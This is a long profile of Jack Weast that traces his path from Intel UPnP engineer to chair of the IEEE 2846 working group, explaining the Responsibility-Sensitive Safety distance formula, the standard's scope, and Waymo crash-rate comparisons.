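# Jack Weast: from Intel engineer to vice president for automated vehicle standards at Mobileye

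## Who is Jack Weast, and what came before the work on self-driving cars?

Jack Weast is a software engineer and executive who joined the chipmaker Intel in 1999 and later worked on how to define safe driving for self-driving cars. From 2018 to 2022 he was also vice president for automated vehicle standards at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. There he promoted Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's mathematical model of safe driving, and chaired the group that wrote IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions such models must include about other road users. He later ran Intel's automotive chip business, which Intel decided in June 2025 to close.

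Weast began working on cars fairly late in his career. Before that, he worked on laptops, home networks, television and, judging by the patents, wearable devices. The record of that period is thin, consisting of one book, some patent filings, a student project and a handful of short biographies.

| Date | Post or event |
|---|---|
| March 1999 | Joins Intel |
| Early 2000s | Senior software engineer, leading development of home media devices; co-writes a book on UPnP |
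| 2011–12 | Intel's liaison for a student project on television |
| September 2018 to April 2022 | Vice president at Mobileye, while keeping a rank at Intel |
| By May 2021 | Intel Fellow |
| After Mobileye | Vice president and general manager of Intel Automotive |
| June 2025 | Intel decides to close the automotive business |

The months for Intel and Mobileye come from The Org's *Jack Weast*, an undated profile on a site that publishes organisation charts.

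Intel promotes engineers on two career ladders. The management ladder, for those who manage people and budgets, goes up to vice president and beyond. The technical ladder has the senior titles of principal engineer, senior principal engineer and Intel Fellow, so an engineer can rise a long way without running a department. Early in his Mobileye job, Weast was both a senior principal engineer at Intel and a vice president at Mobileye.

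That arrangement was possible because Intel owned Mobileye. Intel bought the company in 2017 and relisted it on the stock market in 2022, some months after Weast left. Mobileye is best known for camera-based driver assistance functions, such as automatic braking, which help a human driver but leave the driver responsible. It also develops automated driving systems, the hardware and software that drive an automated vehicle.

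### Education and the first years at Intel

Weast earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Portland State University, in the class of 1999, and started at Intel in March of that year. The Org also lists a master's degree in computer science from Oregon Health & Science University, with a focus on systems software, but gives no year. The university had no computer science school until it merged with the Oregon Graduate Institute in 2001, so Weast probably studied for the degree while working at Intel.

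The main source on Weast's early work is the author note to his book, which the bookseller AbeBooks reproduces. He worked on power management and "mobility issues" in laptops. He then developed Bluetooth devices, which exchange data over short-range radio, and embedded Linux devices, meaning small single-purpose machines that run the Linux operating system, on Intel's low-power XScale chips. By the time of the book, he was a senior software engineer leading development of devices that distribute media around the house. They used Universal Plug and Play (UPnP), a set of network protocols that lets home devices find and control one another without manual setup.

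An Intel product from the same period gives an idea of such a device. According to an Intel press release (2003), the company showed a "digital media adapter" at its developer conference in autumn 2002. The box received music, pictures and video from a PC over a wireless network, using UPnP, and plugged into a television or stereo with ordinary cables, as a DVD player would. The release does not mention Weast, and there is no evidence that he worked on it.

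### How UPnP works

In 2002, setup was a bigger difficulty than the wireless link. To connect two machines, a household had to know something about network addresses and ports, and often had to install a driver, software written for one particular product. UPnP replaced the drivers with common protocols. Jeronimo (2004) reported in *It Just Works* that UPnP dated from 1999 and that the industry body behind it, the UPnP Forum, had more than 700 member companies by October 2004.

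When a family plays music stored on a PC in the study through the television in the living room, the PC is the device in UPnP terms because it offers a service, and the television is the control point because it makes the requests. The official specification, *UPnP Device Architecture 1.1* (Presser, Farrell and colleagues, 2008), divides the process into addressing, discovery, description, control, eventing and presentation.

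Addressing comes first because neither machine can send anything useful without a network address. Each looks for a DHCP server, a program that hands out addresses and in most homes runs on the router. If there is none, the machine picks an address from a reserved range and tests it before using it.

For discovery, the PC sends every machine on the network a short message that announces a music server and gives the web address of its full description. It repeats the announcement from time to time so that a television switched on later can still find the server. The television can also search for servers itself, and a PC that leaves the network in an orderly way sends a message to cancel its announcement.

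The television then fetches the description, an XML text file. The file contains the manufacturer, model and serial number, and a list of services. For each service, it gives the web addresses for commands, for subscriptions, and for a second file that lists the service's actions and the inputs each one takes. With these files, the television can operate a PC even if the television's makers had never heard of it.

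Control is the part the family notices. When someone opens the music menu, the television sends a request to the command address, and the PC returns a list of songs. After another request to select a song, the music travels over the home network to the television.

Eventing then keeps the two machines in sync. The television subscribes to the music service, and the PC notifies it when something changes, such as when somebody adds an album. The subscription lapses after a set time unless the television renews it. Jeronimo points out that a control point cannot subscribe to one variable and ignore the rest. The last step, presentation, provides a web page on the PC where a person can check the music server or change its settings.

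### The book

*UPnP Design by Example*, which Intel Press published in 2003, covers the same ground for programmers who have to build the device. Weast wrote it with Michael Jeronimo, then a software architect at Intel. According to the publisher's description on AbeBooks, the book has a "developer to developer" style and includes packet traces (recordings of the messages that machines exchange), code samples and screenshots. It is meant for software developers who are curious about UPnP or about to add it to a product, and who have questions such as which development kit to choose and which pitfalls to expect.

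In the core of the book, the reader builds one device by choosing a development kit, adding discovery, defining the services, handling subscriptions and adding the presentation page. Later chapters cover audio and video, internet gateways and a simpler control protocol for small devices. The book came with a CD-ROM that had everything a buyer needed to start work. According to the Open Connectivity Foundation, which keeps the UPnP Forum's documents, the disc contains the example code in C, the complete UPnP specifications, Intel's development kit for Linux with its source code, and tools for watching UPnP traffic.

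Weast's documented part in UPnP was building devices and teaching others to build them. The author note gives Jeronimo a role in one of the UPnP Forum's working committees and "active" involvement in standards work, while for Weast it mentions devices and conference talks. The 2008 specification lists three Intel employees as authors. Weast is not among them, although Presser and colleagues warn that the list may be incomplete. Biographies from his Mobileye years credit him with contributions to standards across several industries but name none from this period. They mention one book, the only one documented.

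### From 2004 to 2015

There is little record of Weast's work in the years after the book. Biographies from his time at Mobileye mention a "wide range of industry-first products" without naming any, and they give no job title, team or project for the decade after 2004.

The little evidence available suggests that Weast worked on television and graphics before self-driving cars. In the academic year 2011–12, he was the company contact for four computer science students at Harvey Mudd College in California who did a project for Intel's site in Hillsboro, Oregon. The college's summary, *Rethinking Modern Media* (2012), describes a way for viewers to move through a programme by its content and context instead of along a timeline, and a new version of the viewing party, in which people watch something together.

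Intel had been selling chips for this market for some years. Intel (2008) announced the CE 3100, the first in a new family of chips for consumer electronics, and a plan to bring the internet to television. No source shows that Weast worked on that product line.

More of Jack Weast's work appears in patents under the name John C. Weast, who is almost certainly the same person, although no document says so outright. John C. Weast lives in Portland and has assigned nearly all his patents to Intel. In July 2013, a year after the student project, he filed an application as sole inventor that became Weast (2017), *Presenting Advertisements During Media Content Seek*. It concerns adverts that appear while a viewer skips through a video, an activity the students had been rethinking. Two patents from 2025 have titles about the independent safety monitoring of automated driving systems and about "culturally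 sensitive driving by automated vehicles". Intel is unlikely to have employed two Weasts in Portland with these interests.

*Full Screen Processing in Multi-Application Environments* (Zhao, Weast and Wang, 2019) describes a way of running several graphics programs at once that treats the one in front differently from those behind it. The three applied for the patent in June 2011, and the patent office did not grant it until August 2020. The advertising patent took more than three and a half years. Patents granted in 2017 are therefore better evidence of Weast's work a few years earlier. Patent Leaderboard, a site that compiles US patent data, lists nine for that year. Four have wearable devices in the title, and one is about controlling the air quality inside a car.

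### The patent record

Patent Leaderboard's *John C. Weast* lists 100 US patents up to the end of 2025, the first from 2005 and the latest from November 2025. Intel holds 99 of them by the site's count. Weast's biographies give lower figures because they are older, and comparing those figures with the yearly lists shows roughly how old.

The lowest figure, 19 patents, is in the Computer History Museum's *Jack Weast*. The site's 2017 and 2018 lists alone contain 22 patents, so that figure was out of date by the end of 2018. The biography was probably written that autumn, because it already includes the Mobileye title, which dates from September 2018. A second profile on The Org gives 29 patents and "more than 20 years at Intel". Weast reached 20 years there in March 2019, and according to the 2019 list, the patent total had passed 29 by August. The profile's text is evidently older than its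 heading, because it still gives Weast's title as senior principal engineer, while the heading has Fellow.

Two sources give the figure "over 40". SEMI's *Jack Weast*, an undated biography for an online forum of the chip industry's trade association, still lists Weast as a senior principal engineer. The programme for IEEE's *What Are the Roadblocks for Wide-Scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), an online event on 18 May 2021, lists him as a Fellow. Adding the 2020 list brings the total above 40 by September 2020 at the latest. The figures in the biographies and the patent data rise together, which is one more reason to think that Jack and John C. are the same man.

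A hundred patents can represent fewer than a hundred inventions, because a US applicant can get several patents from one original filing. The title "Compute optimizations for low precision machine learning operations" appears at least six times, each time with 16 co-inventors besides Weast. Many of the patents since 2019 are similar large-team filings on how graphics processors handle machine learning, and they don't show what any one inventor contributed. The advertising patent and a series on logging in through wearable devices, where Weast is the only inventor, are better evidence of his own ideas.

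Weast was one of three inventors on US patent 10,152,336, *Technologies for managing sensor conflicts* (Johnson, Kohlenberg and Weast, 2018), granted on 11 December 2018. It deals with machines that have many sensors, some of which will eventually give conflicting readings. For instance, an accelerometer may indicate fast movement while a camera shows a scene that hardly changes. The inventors say the usual method is to interpret each signal fully, down to an exact speed, before comparing them. This takes time, and the effort is wasted if one of the sensors is faulty.

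Their machine first reduces each signal to a crude statement, which they call an implication, such as "the device is moving" or "it is dark here". It then checks the statements against rules about which statements should occur together. For example, if the motion sensor implies movement, the camera should too. The manufacturer can write these rules in advance, or the machine can learn them from its own sensor readings during a training period.

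When two implications clash, the machine applies what the inventors call "discomfort" to itself, for example by slowing a running process, sending alerts to its processor or loading the processor with extra data. The penalty grows with the importance of the conflict and can keep growing until the machine resolves it. Intel's filing compares this to the nausea people feel when an ear infection makes signals from the inner ear conflict with what they see. The penalty is presumably meant to keep the machine from running for long with an unresolved contradiction. This may not work better than a plain error message, and a patent does not have to show that it would. The patent is about Internet of Things systems with hundreds or thousands of sensors, but a car that has to reconcile several sensors at speed faces the same difficulty.

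### Portland State

Biographies from IEEE, SEMI and The Org list Weast as an adjunct professor, usually a part-time teaching position, at his first university. The Computer History Museum lists him as an associate professor, but that is normally a full-time rank and unlikely for someone working full-time at Intel. None of these biographies includes what he taught or when.

He also belongs to the Academy of Distinguished Alumni of the university's engineering college, which honours graduates for their achievements and service in engineering or computer science. Portland State University's roster lists him as "Jack Weast '99", of Intel, but gives no year of induction. He was not in the class of 2021, which Portland State University (2021) lists in its programme. The biography that credits him with 29 patents already describes the induction as recent, and the one that credits him with 19 does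 not mention it, so the most likely date is 2019.

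## How did an Intel architect come to lead work on safety standards at Mobileye?

Intel created its Automated Driving Group in November 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that Doug Davis, who had managed Intel's Internet of Things business, would lead it, and that Kathy Winter, formerly of the car-parts supplier Delphi, would be general manager. Weast was the engineer responsible for the whole system. *Intel's Car, Connectivity, & Cloud Solutions for Automated Driving*, an undated episode of the company podcast Intel Chip Chat, lists him as a principal engineer and chief systems engineer. An Automotive World interview is probably later, since it gives him the higher rank of senior principal engineer and the title of chief systems architect.

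The system included the car, a data centre and the wireless link between them. A self-driving car has to make urgent decisions on board because it cannot wait for a distant computer to reply, but a data centre is better suited to slow, heavy computing such as training the driving software and updating maps. A choice about one part affects the others. For example, a car that sends back less sensor data can use a cheaper link, but this leaves less data for training the software.

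Intel wanted to sell technology for all of this. When Intel announced it would buy 15% of the mapping company HERE, it listed in-vehicle computing, high-speed wireless, and cloud computing with machine learning as its assets for autonomous driving. Weast's task was to make them work as one design, though it is unclear which parts of the design were his.

### The move to Mobileye

Intel paid $15.3 billion for Mobileye, according to *Intel Chips Help Waymo's Self-Driving Minivans Make Decisions in Real Time* (Korosec, 2017). In the Autonocast podcast episode *Jack Weast of Intel*, the hosts took the purchase as a sign that Intel did not want to miss self-driving cars as it had missed mobile phones. Mobileye had contracts with some of the biggest car makers and more than a decade of experience with cameras. It also had a proposal for defining safe driving, which Weast's new job was to promote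 and help turn into a standard.

Better sources support The Org's dates for the Mobileye post, September 2018 to April 2022. Intel (2018) already called Weast vice president of automated vehicle standards at Mobileye in an 11 October 2018 release about a new research institute in Arizona. A podcast notice of 26 April from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *New Episode of The Overtake Now Available* (2022), still gave him that title. By June, he had stepped down as chair of the standards group for a new position at Intel, according to an IEEE (2022) status report.

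Neither company explained why an Intel engineer got the job, but Weast has said why the work attracted him. In *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, an interview with IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineering society IEEE, he recalled talking to people at other companies after Mobileye published its model. They also wanted one answer for the whole industry rather than a separate one from each company.

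Weast was also promoted at Intel during these years. Intel still called him a senior principal engineer in December 2019, but he was an Intel Fellow by 26 February 2021, the date of SAE Tomorrow Today's *Why Passengers' Boredom Is a Good Thing with Intel Corporation* (2021). By April 2022 he was also chief technology officer of Intel's Corporate Strategy Office, though it is unclear what he did there. His IEEE biography from May 2021 does not mention that post, which suggests that he took it up later.

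### How RSS defines a safe distance

Weast promoted Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) but did not invent it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced the model a year before Weast joined Mobileye. In its releases, Intel credits RSS to Amnon Shashua, then Mobileye's chief executive, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, its chief technology officer.

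Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough. By their figures, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a machine is a thousand times better, a company would have to drive it for about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software. Nor can a company guarantee that its car will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has nowhere to go if the cars beside it swerve into it.

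They therefore set a lower standard: the car must never cause a crash and must allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. This is their interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turn it into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must not assume that others will give way, must take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

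The rule about hitting another car from behind leads to a formula. Suppose that the front car suddenly brakes. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still speeding up during that moment. The smallest safe gap between them is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

- d is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
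- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will apply after that.
- b_max is the hardest braking that it expects of the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third adds the rear car's braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

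As an illustration, take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s². If the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car at only 4, the rear car covers about 13 metres before braking and 88 while braking. The front car covers 39, so the gap has to be about 62 metres. Other assumptions give very different results at the same speed:

| Response time, ρ (s) | Rear car's braking, b_min (m/s²) | Front car's braking, b_max (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) |
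|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 4 | No limit | 101 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 8 | 111 |

The assumed values therefore determine how cautious the car is. Without an assumed limit on the front car's braking, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally under that rule.

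When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, but must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. The car can check each surrounding vehicle separately and then obey the strictest limit, which keeps the computing manageable.

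The proof depends on those conditions, and the rear car cannot determine how good the front car's brakes are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulation should set the values, perhaps with different ones for wet or icy roads.

In January 2019, Intel (2019) announced that the French parts supplier Valeo would work with it on standards and that the Chinese technology company Baidu had built an open-source version of RSS. Intel also reported that China ITS, a Chinese standards body, had approved a proposal for a standard based on the model, and that Intel would chair the group. The announcement, which included a supporting quotation from Weast, was publicity from the model's owner, and the Chinese standard was still far from finished.

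### The trouble with real roads

The formula needs values for grip, braking and speed that a car on the road can only estimate. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined how this uncertainty affects the proof. They knew of no other published analysis of whether the RSS equations were correct and complete. Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk worked at Edge Case Research in Pittsburgh, but the paper was not outside criticism, since Intel paid for the research and Weast was a co-author.

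They found that the formula itself can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their stopping positions. Suppose the rear car has much better brakes, with b_min at 9 m/s² and b_max at 5, and the other values are as in the example above. The formula then gives a safe gap of zero because the rear car stops in a shorter distance. But the rear car is still speeding up when the front car starts to brake, so it needs a gap of about 3 metres to avoid a collision. The 2017 proof assumed that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, so it did not cover this case. Koopman and colleagues added an equation that does.

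Real road conditions cause more serious problems. Braking depends on grip, which changes with the tyres, the road surface and the weather. On a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes, and in a bend the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. Brakes fade when they overheat. Two cars on the same snowy road can stop in different distances if one has its wheels in a cleared track and the other is slightly to the side, on ice. Sensors also make errors, and a long run of bad readings is unlikely but possible.

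If a designer assumed the worst about everything, the car would be almost useless. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. With good brakes and a good surface for both, the gap was about 40 metres. With the rear car on ice and the front car on a good surface, it was nearly 700 metres, and nobody would accept a car that left that much room on a summer day.

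Their answer is to divide the vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive. One small domain might cover flat, dry, divided highways at 54 to 56 mph, and another might cover icy hills. Engineers would use RSS to prove a safe distance for the worst case within each domain. The car would have to determine which domain it was in, and could use probabilities to do so. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should allow for a child following it, and on a bridge in near-freezing weather it should allow for ice it has not detected. If conditions fit none of its domains, it would usually make a safe stop. A company could start with a car that kept below about 20 km/h in most conditions and add faster domains as it tested them.

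This is a sensible way to save the proofs, but the uncertainty remains, as Koopman and colleagues acknowledge. A car that mistakes ice for wet tarmac will keep a distance proven safe only for wet tarmac. They also left a full mathematical treatment of switching between domains to later work. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a paper on adaptive safety limits, starts from the same complaint that values fixed at the design stage are either unsafe or too cautious on real roads. It uses a vision-language model, an AI system that handles both images and text, to adapt the limits to the surroundings.

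Koopman and colleagues also recommended more work with governments and standards organisations to find a practical balance between safety and usefulness, work that Weast was about to start.

### From one company's model to IEEE 2846

On 19 December 2019, Intel announced that IEEE had approved a new standards project with Weast as chair. Intel's *IEEE to Define a Formal Model for Safe Automated Vehicle Decision-Making* (2019) describes a planned standard that would establish a mathematical model of how an automated vehicle makes decisions, and a test method and tools to check whether a vehicle conformed. Intel would offer RSS as a starting point, and IEEE expected to publish a first version within a year.

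The group first met on 30 January 2020, according to IEEE meeting records. More than 25 organisations had joined by July, and the membership later grew to about 30. Some members had their own models, and the group's slides, *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), list RSS, SFF (Nvidia's Safety Force Field) and Rulebook among the contributions. Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* names Ford, Waymo, Uber and Zoox among the members, as well as the chip companies Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Arm. The other two officers came from outside Intel. Qi Hommes of Waymo was elected vice chair and Kevin Gay of Uber was elected secretary (IEEE, 2020).

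The finished standard is narrower than the original plan. It gives a set of traffic scenarios and, for each one, the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must take into account. It does not make any model of safe driving compulsory or prescribe how an automated vehicle must behave. In the scenario where one car follows another, a model needs an assumption about how hard the car in front might brake, which is b_max in the RSS formula. Other scenarios involve pedestrians, junctions, vehicles side by side and places with poor visibility. One question in the group's slides was how fast a hidden pedestrian might be moving.

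A developer can meet these requirements with RSS, a competitor's model or its own. The standard includes ways to check that a model has considered the assumptions, but only for information. The group's reasons for giving up the larger plan are not documented. Companies with competing models probably found it easier to agree on what a model should consider than on the model itself.

Each member organisation had one vote. Once the members had agreed, the draft went to the sponsoring IEEE society and to a ballot group that IEEE assembled to review it. The IEEE standards board approved it on 24 March 2022, and IEEE (2022) published it on 22 April, more than two years after the first meeting.

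Weast led the group throughout and spoke for it in public. He told Fierce Sensors that the group had presented the standard to the US road safety regulator, officials in China and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which writes vehicle regulations that many countries use. There is no record of which passages he drafted or which disagreements he settled. Because he worked for Mobileye's parent company, other members had reason to watch for favouritism, but the standard does not require anyone to use RSS.

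The standard also doesn't specify numerical values. Weast compared them to speed limits, where a regulator decides how much risk is acceptable on a given road, and said governments should choose the values for automated vehicles in the same way. In the illustration above, a regulator that raised the assumed braking of the front car from 6 to 8 m/s² would add 13 metres to the gap. But the gap depends just as much on the following car's response time and braking, and the standard leaves the vehicle's own behaviour to others.

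IEEE 2846 also omits sensor errors. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer that follows it therefore still has to deal with much of what Koopman and colleagues described.

### The standard since 2022

Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over from Weast as acting chair, and by January 2023 Kevin Gay was chair. IEEE (2023) planned two additions for early 2024. The first, IEEE 3321-2024, is a guide to using IEEE 2846. It covers how to decide which scenarios and assumptions apply, how to update them as a situation changes, and how to find and check suitable values. The second, an amendment numbered 2846a-2025, took until 2025 and adds lane changes and more types of road user. In December 2026, IEEE 2846 was an active standard and the group had no projects under way.

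Researchers have begun to look for the missing numbers. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) presents a way to derive them from recordings of real traffic. But average human behaviour may be a poor guide. The calibration studies that *VLM-CASE* reviews found that values based on it could be too risky in bad conditions and needlessly cautious in good ones.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines IEEE 2846 with two broader safety standards: ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. It takes from IEEE 2846 what a car may expect of other people on the road, and adds what those people may expect of the car.

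These research uses do not show that any regulator has adopted the assumptions and set values for them, which Weast had described as the next step. Until one does, manufacturers choose the values. The 2022 text gives them limited help. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the text leaves open how the assumptions should depend on where a vehicle will drive and what its makers want it to do.

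IEEE 2846 also has no official test of conformity, and two vehicles that both follow it may not be safe around each other, as *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out. RSS guaranteed that there would be no accidents if all road users kept to its assumptions and responded properly. IEEE 2846 cannot guarantee this because it lets each developer choose its own model, and also its own numbers where no regulator has set them.

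## What has Weast argued in public about how machines should drive?

Weast called for a shared definition of safe driving from before the IEEE group existed until he left Mobileye in 2022. His argument began with the people who would ride in the cars.

### Trust and openness

"People are downright scared of robot cars," Weast said in Energy Magazine (2018) that April, some months before he joined Mobileye. He cited a survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, in which 75% of Americans said they were afraid to ride in one. At the time, he expected riders to trust the cars if Intel designed the interaction between car and rider to be informative and comfortable.

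In January 2019, at the CES consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, Weast told the news channel Cheddar that companies had a responsibility to explain how their cars make decisions. As Aiello reported, he did not want decision-making to be "a black box that nobody can see or understand". He wanted consumers and governments to be able to learn why a car did something and say whether they agreed. He also hoped that people who got used to driver assistance in ordinary cars would be less afraid of full automation.

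The second remedy is stronger, because a friendly display can calm a rider without giving anyone a way to check the car. But few frightened passengers will work through a formula, so publishing one is more useful to regulators and engineers. The formula also covers only part of the system, since a car that fails to notice a pedestrian can follow a published rule perfectly and still hit them.

### Four definitions that Weast rejected

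In June 2019, Weast spoke at a workshop held by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Developer perspective*, he considered and rejected four possible definitions of safe driving for an automated vehicle.

He started with a statistical standard, that a self-driving car should be measurably better than a human driver. The number of miles a company's cars have driven without a crash is a weak measure of this because miles in different places are not equivalent. A million miles on wide, dry suburban roads is little evidence of how a car will drive in a crowded city centre. Counting disengagements, when the system hands over to a human, has the same weakness. It also gives companies that want a low count a reason to keep their cars away from difficult streets, where they have the most to learn.

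Obeying the traffic rules is not enough, because other people break them. A car with a green light still has to respond sensibly when another driver runs the red. Much of driving also depends on habits that traffic codes don't spell out, such as how much room to leave when changing lanes. In *Bumper Bowling and Driver Safety*, an EE Times podcast from October 2020, Weast described RSS as a way to express these implicit rules mathematically.

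The third candidate was to avoid collisions at all costs, a goal a car could best meet by staying parked. Weast wrote no objection to it in his slides, but he began them by describing human driving as a balance between safety and efficiency.

The remaining option was to run a long list of test scenarios in simulation. Weast objected that there is always one more test to add, and that developers will build for the tests they know about. He also argued that it is hard to compare one company's simulator with another's, and that nobody can prove the simulated drivers and pedestrians behave like real ones, as they must.

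Part of this criticism applies to IEEE 2846. Any list of scenarios can be incomplete, and the group has already had to extend this one. There is less temptation to build for these scenarios, though, because they are not a test to pass.

Weast then discussed standards that existed or were in preparation. He called ISO 26262, the standard on electronic faults, essential but "not the full picture", and found ISO 21448, on design shortcomings, open to interpretation. UL 4600 covers what goes into a company's safety report, but the report's argument rests on the company's own definition of safety, and Weast asked who would decide whether that definition was right. He wanted industry and government to write a common standard together. In a second set of slides for the workshop, Weast reported that Mobileye was using RSS in its test fleet and that universities in the United States, China and Europe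 had research centres for it.

In the slides, Weast makes a good case that none of the four measures is enough alone. He doesn't establish that a formal model would be enough, and he did not quite say so. In 2020 he told EE Times that no sensor is accurate all the time. Mobileye planned to build one system that drove with cameras and another that drove with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and then combine them. He compared this to carrying an iPhone in one pocket and an Android phone in the other, since both are unlikely to fail at once. The comparison only works if the systems fail independently, and bad weather, for example, can affect cameras and lidar together.

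He argued more convincingly that a sensor error matters when it leads the car to break the safety model, for instance by following too closely. Misidentifying a mailbox in a park 300 metres away puts nobody in danger. An explicit model therefore helps engineers separate dangerous errors from harmless ones, which a count of errors cannot do.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

In the interview with IEEE SA, after the ballot group had approved the draft standard, Weast defined safe driving as driving at a "societally acceptable risk balance" and proving it. He used the example of a driving test, in which a learner has to know the rules and also show the examiner that they drive in a way society accepts. An examiner judges this by eye, whereas a machine's limits can be exact numbers.

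Weast wanted regulators to set the values in Mobileye's safety model, as they set speed limits, and these could differ between countries. He told EE Times that people in Israel drive much closer side by side than Americans do, so a manoeuvre acceptable in Jerusalem might not be possible under the values chosen for the United States. Mobileye kept the model separate from the parts of the software that learn from data, so engineers could change how the car drives by changing a value, without retraining the rest.

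The comparison with speed limits is fair about who should decide, but enforcement would be harder. A police officer can measure a car's speed from the roadside, but a regulator would need the developer's cooperation, or a great deal of test driving, to find out the value its software uses for how hard the car in front is assumed to brake.

In the United States, companies still largely regulated themselves and decided when their cars were ready, according to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025). Axios also cited an AAA survey in which most Americans were still afraid of self-driving cars.

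Weast also told IEEE SA that companies should stop competing over what safety means, because rival definitions would confuse buyers and governments, and a company might have to satisfy a different one in every market. With a shared definition, carmakers could compete on the experience of riding in the car, and buyers would not have to compare safety. The argument for a shared definition is persuasive, but the claim that buyers would not have to compare safety is much less so. Two companies can accept the same definition and differ widely in how often their cars crash, and a buyer would want to know that.

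### What driverless cars' crash rates add

The statistical argument was largely hypothetical when Weast rejected it in 2019, as Waymo did not open its driverless taxi service to the public until 2020. There is now far more evidence. In the peer-reviewed Waymo study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. They calculated human crash rates from police reports and state mileage figures, and sorted the crashes into 11 types. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than the human benchmarks.

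Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower. The figures cover surface streets only.

The newest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the crash reports that companies must send to the US road safety regulator. These include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read the descriptions and counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For example, they counted any crash in which an airbag opened, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left. Of 736 crashes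 from 2021 to 2024, 22% qualified, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. The Waymo cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement, but a different judgement probably wouldn't reverse it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar rule to the same kind of reports, and about 27% qualified. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in proportion, the reduction would still be around 60%.

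The results for single cities are less stable:

| City | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS | Injury crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more (small sample) | 84% fewer |

The columns measure different crashes over different periods, so they don't contradict each other. The human benchmarks also differ. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Weast was therefore right that miles in different places are not equivalent, but researchers can compare drivers in the same places and correct for much of the remaining difference. Waymo still cannot adjust for the time of day, because its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

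Another difficulty is that driverless taxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. In one comparison, Jang found that 28% of the driverless crashes caused an injury, against 66% of the human ones. When someone was in the driverless car, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars affect how bad a crash is, but they don't explain why Waymo's cars crash less often. Waymo also points out that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by 82% too.

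The types of crash are closer to what Weast was talking about. The first rule of RSS is not to hit the car in front, and Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. Jang looked only at the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars and found that they were hit about eight times for every time they hit another car. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Crash records can therefore show how a car drives as well as how often it crashes, but these studies don't show that RSS works, because they did not test any particular safety model.

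Statistics have proved much more useful than Weast suggested in his slides, at least for judging a fleet that has already driven a long way. They help less before a launch, when a developer has to decide how a car should behave and a regulator has to decide whether to allow it. Waymo pools the miles from successive versions of its software because splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions, so the totals are weak evidence about the next version. It also says the data are not meant to settle whether its cars are "safe enough", and for that it relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it prepares before release. Its cars have not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. Waymo has also used simulations of past fatal crashes as evidence, but Weast's doubts about simulated road users apply to those.

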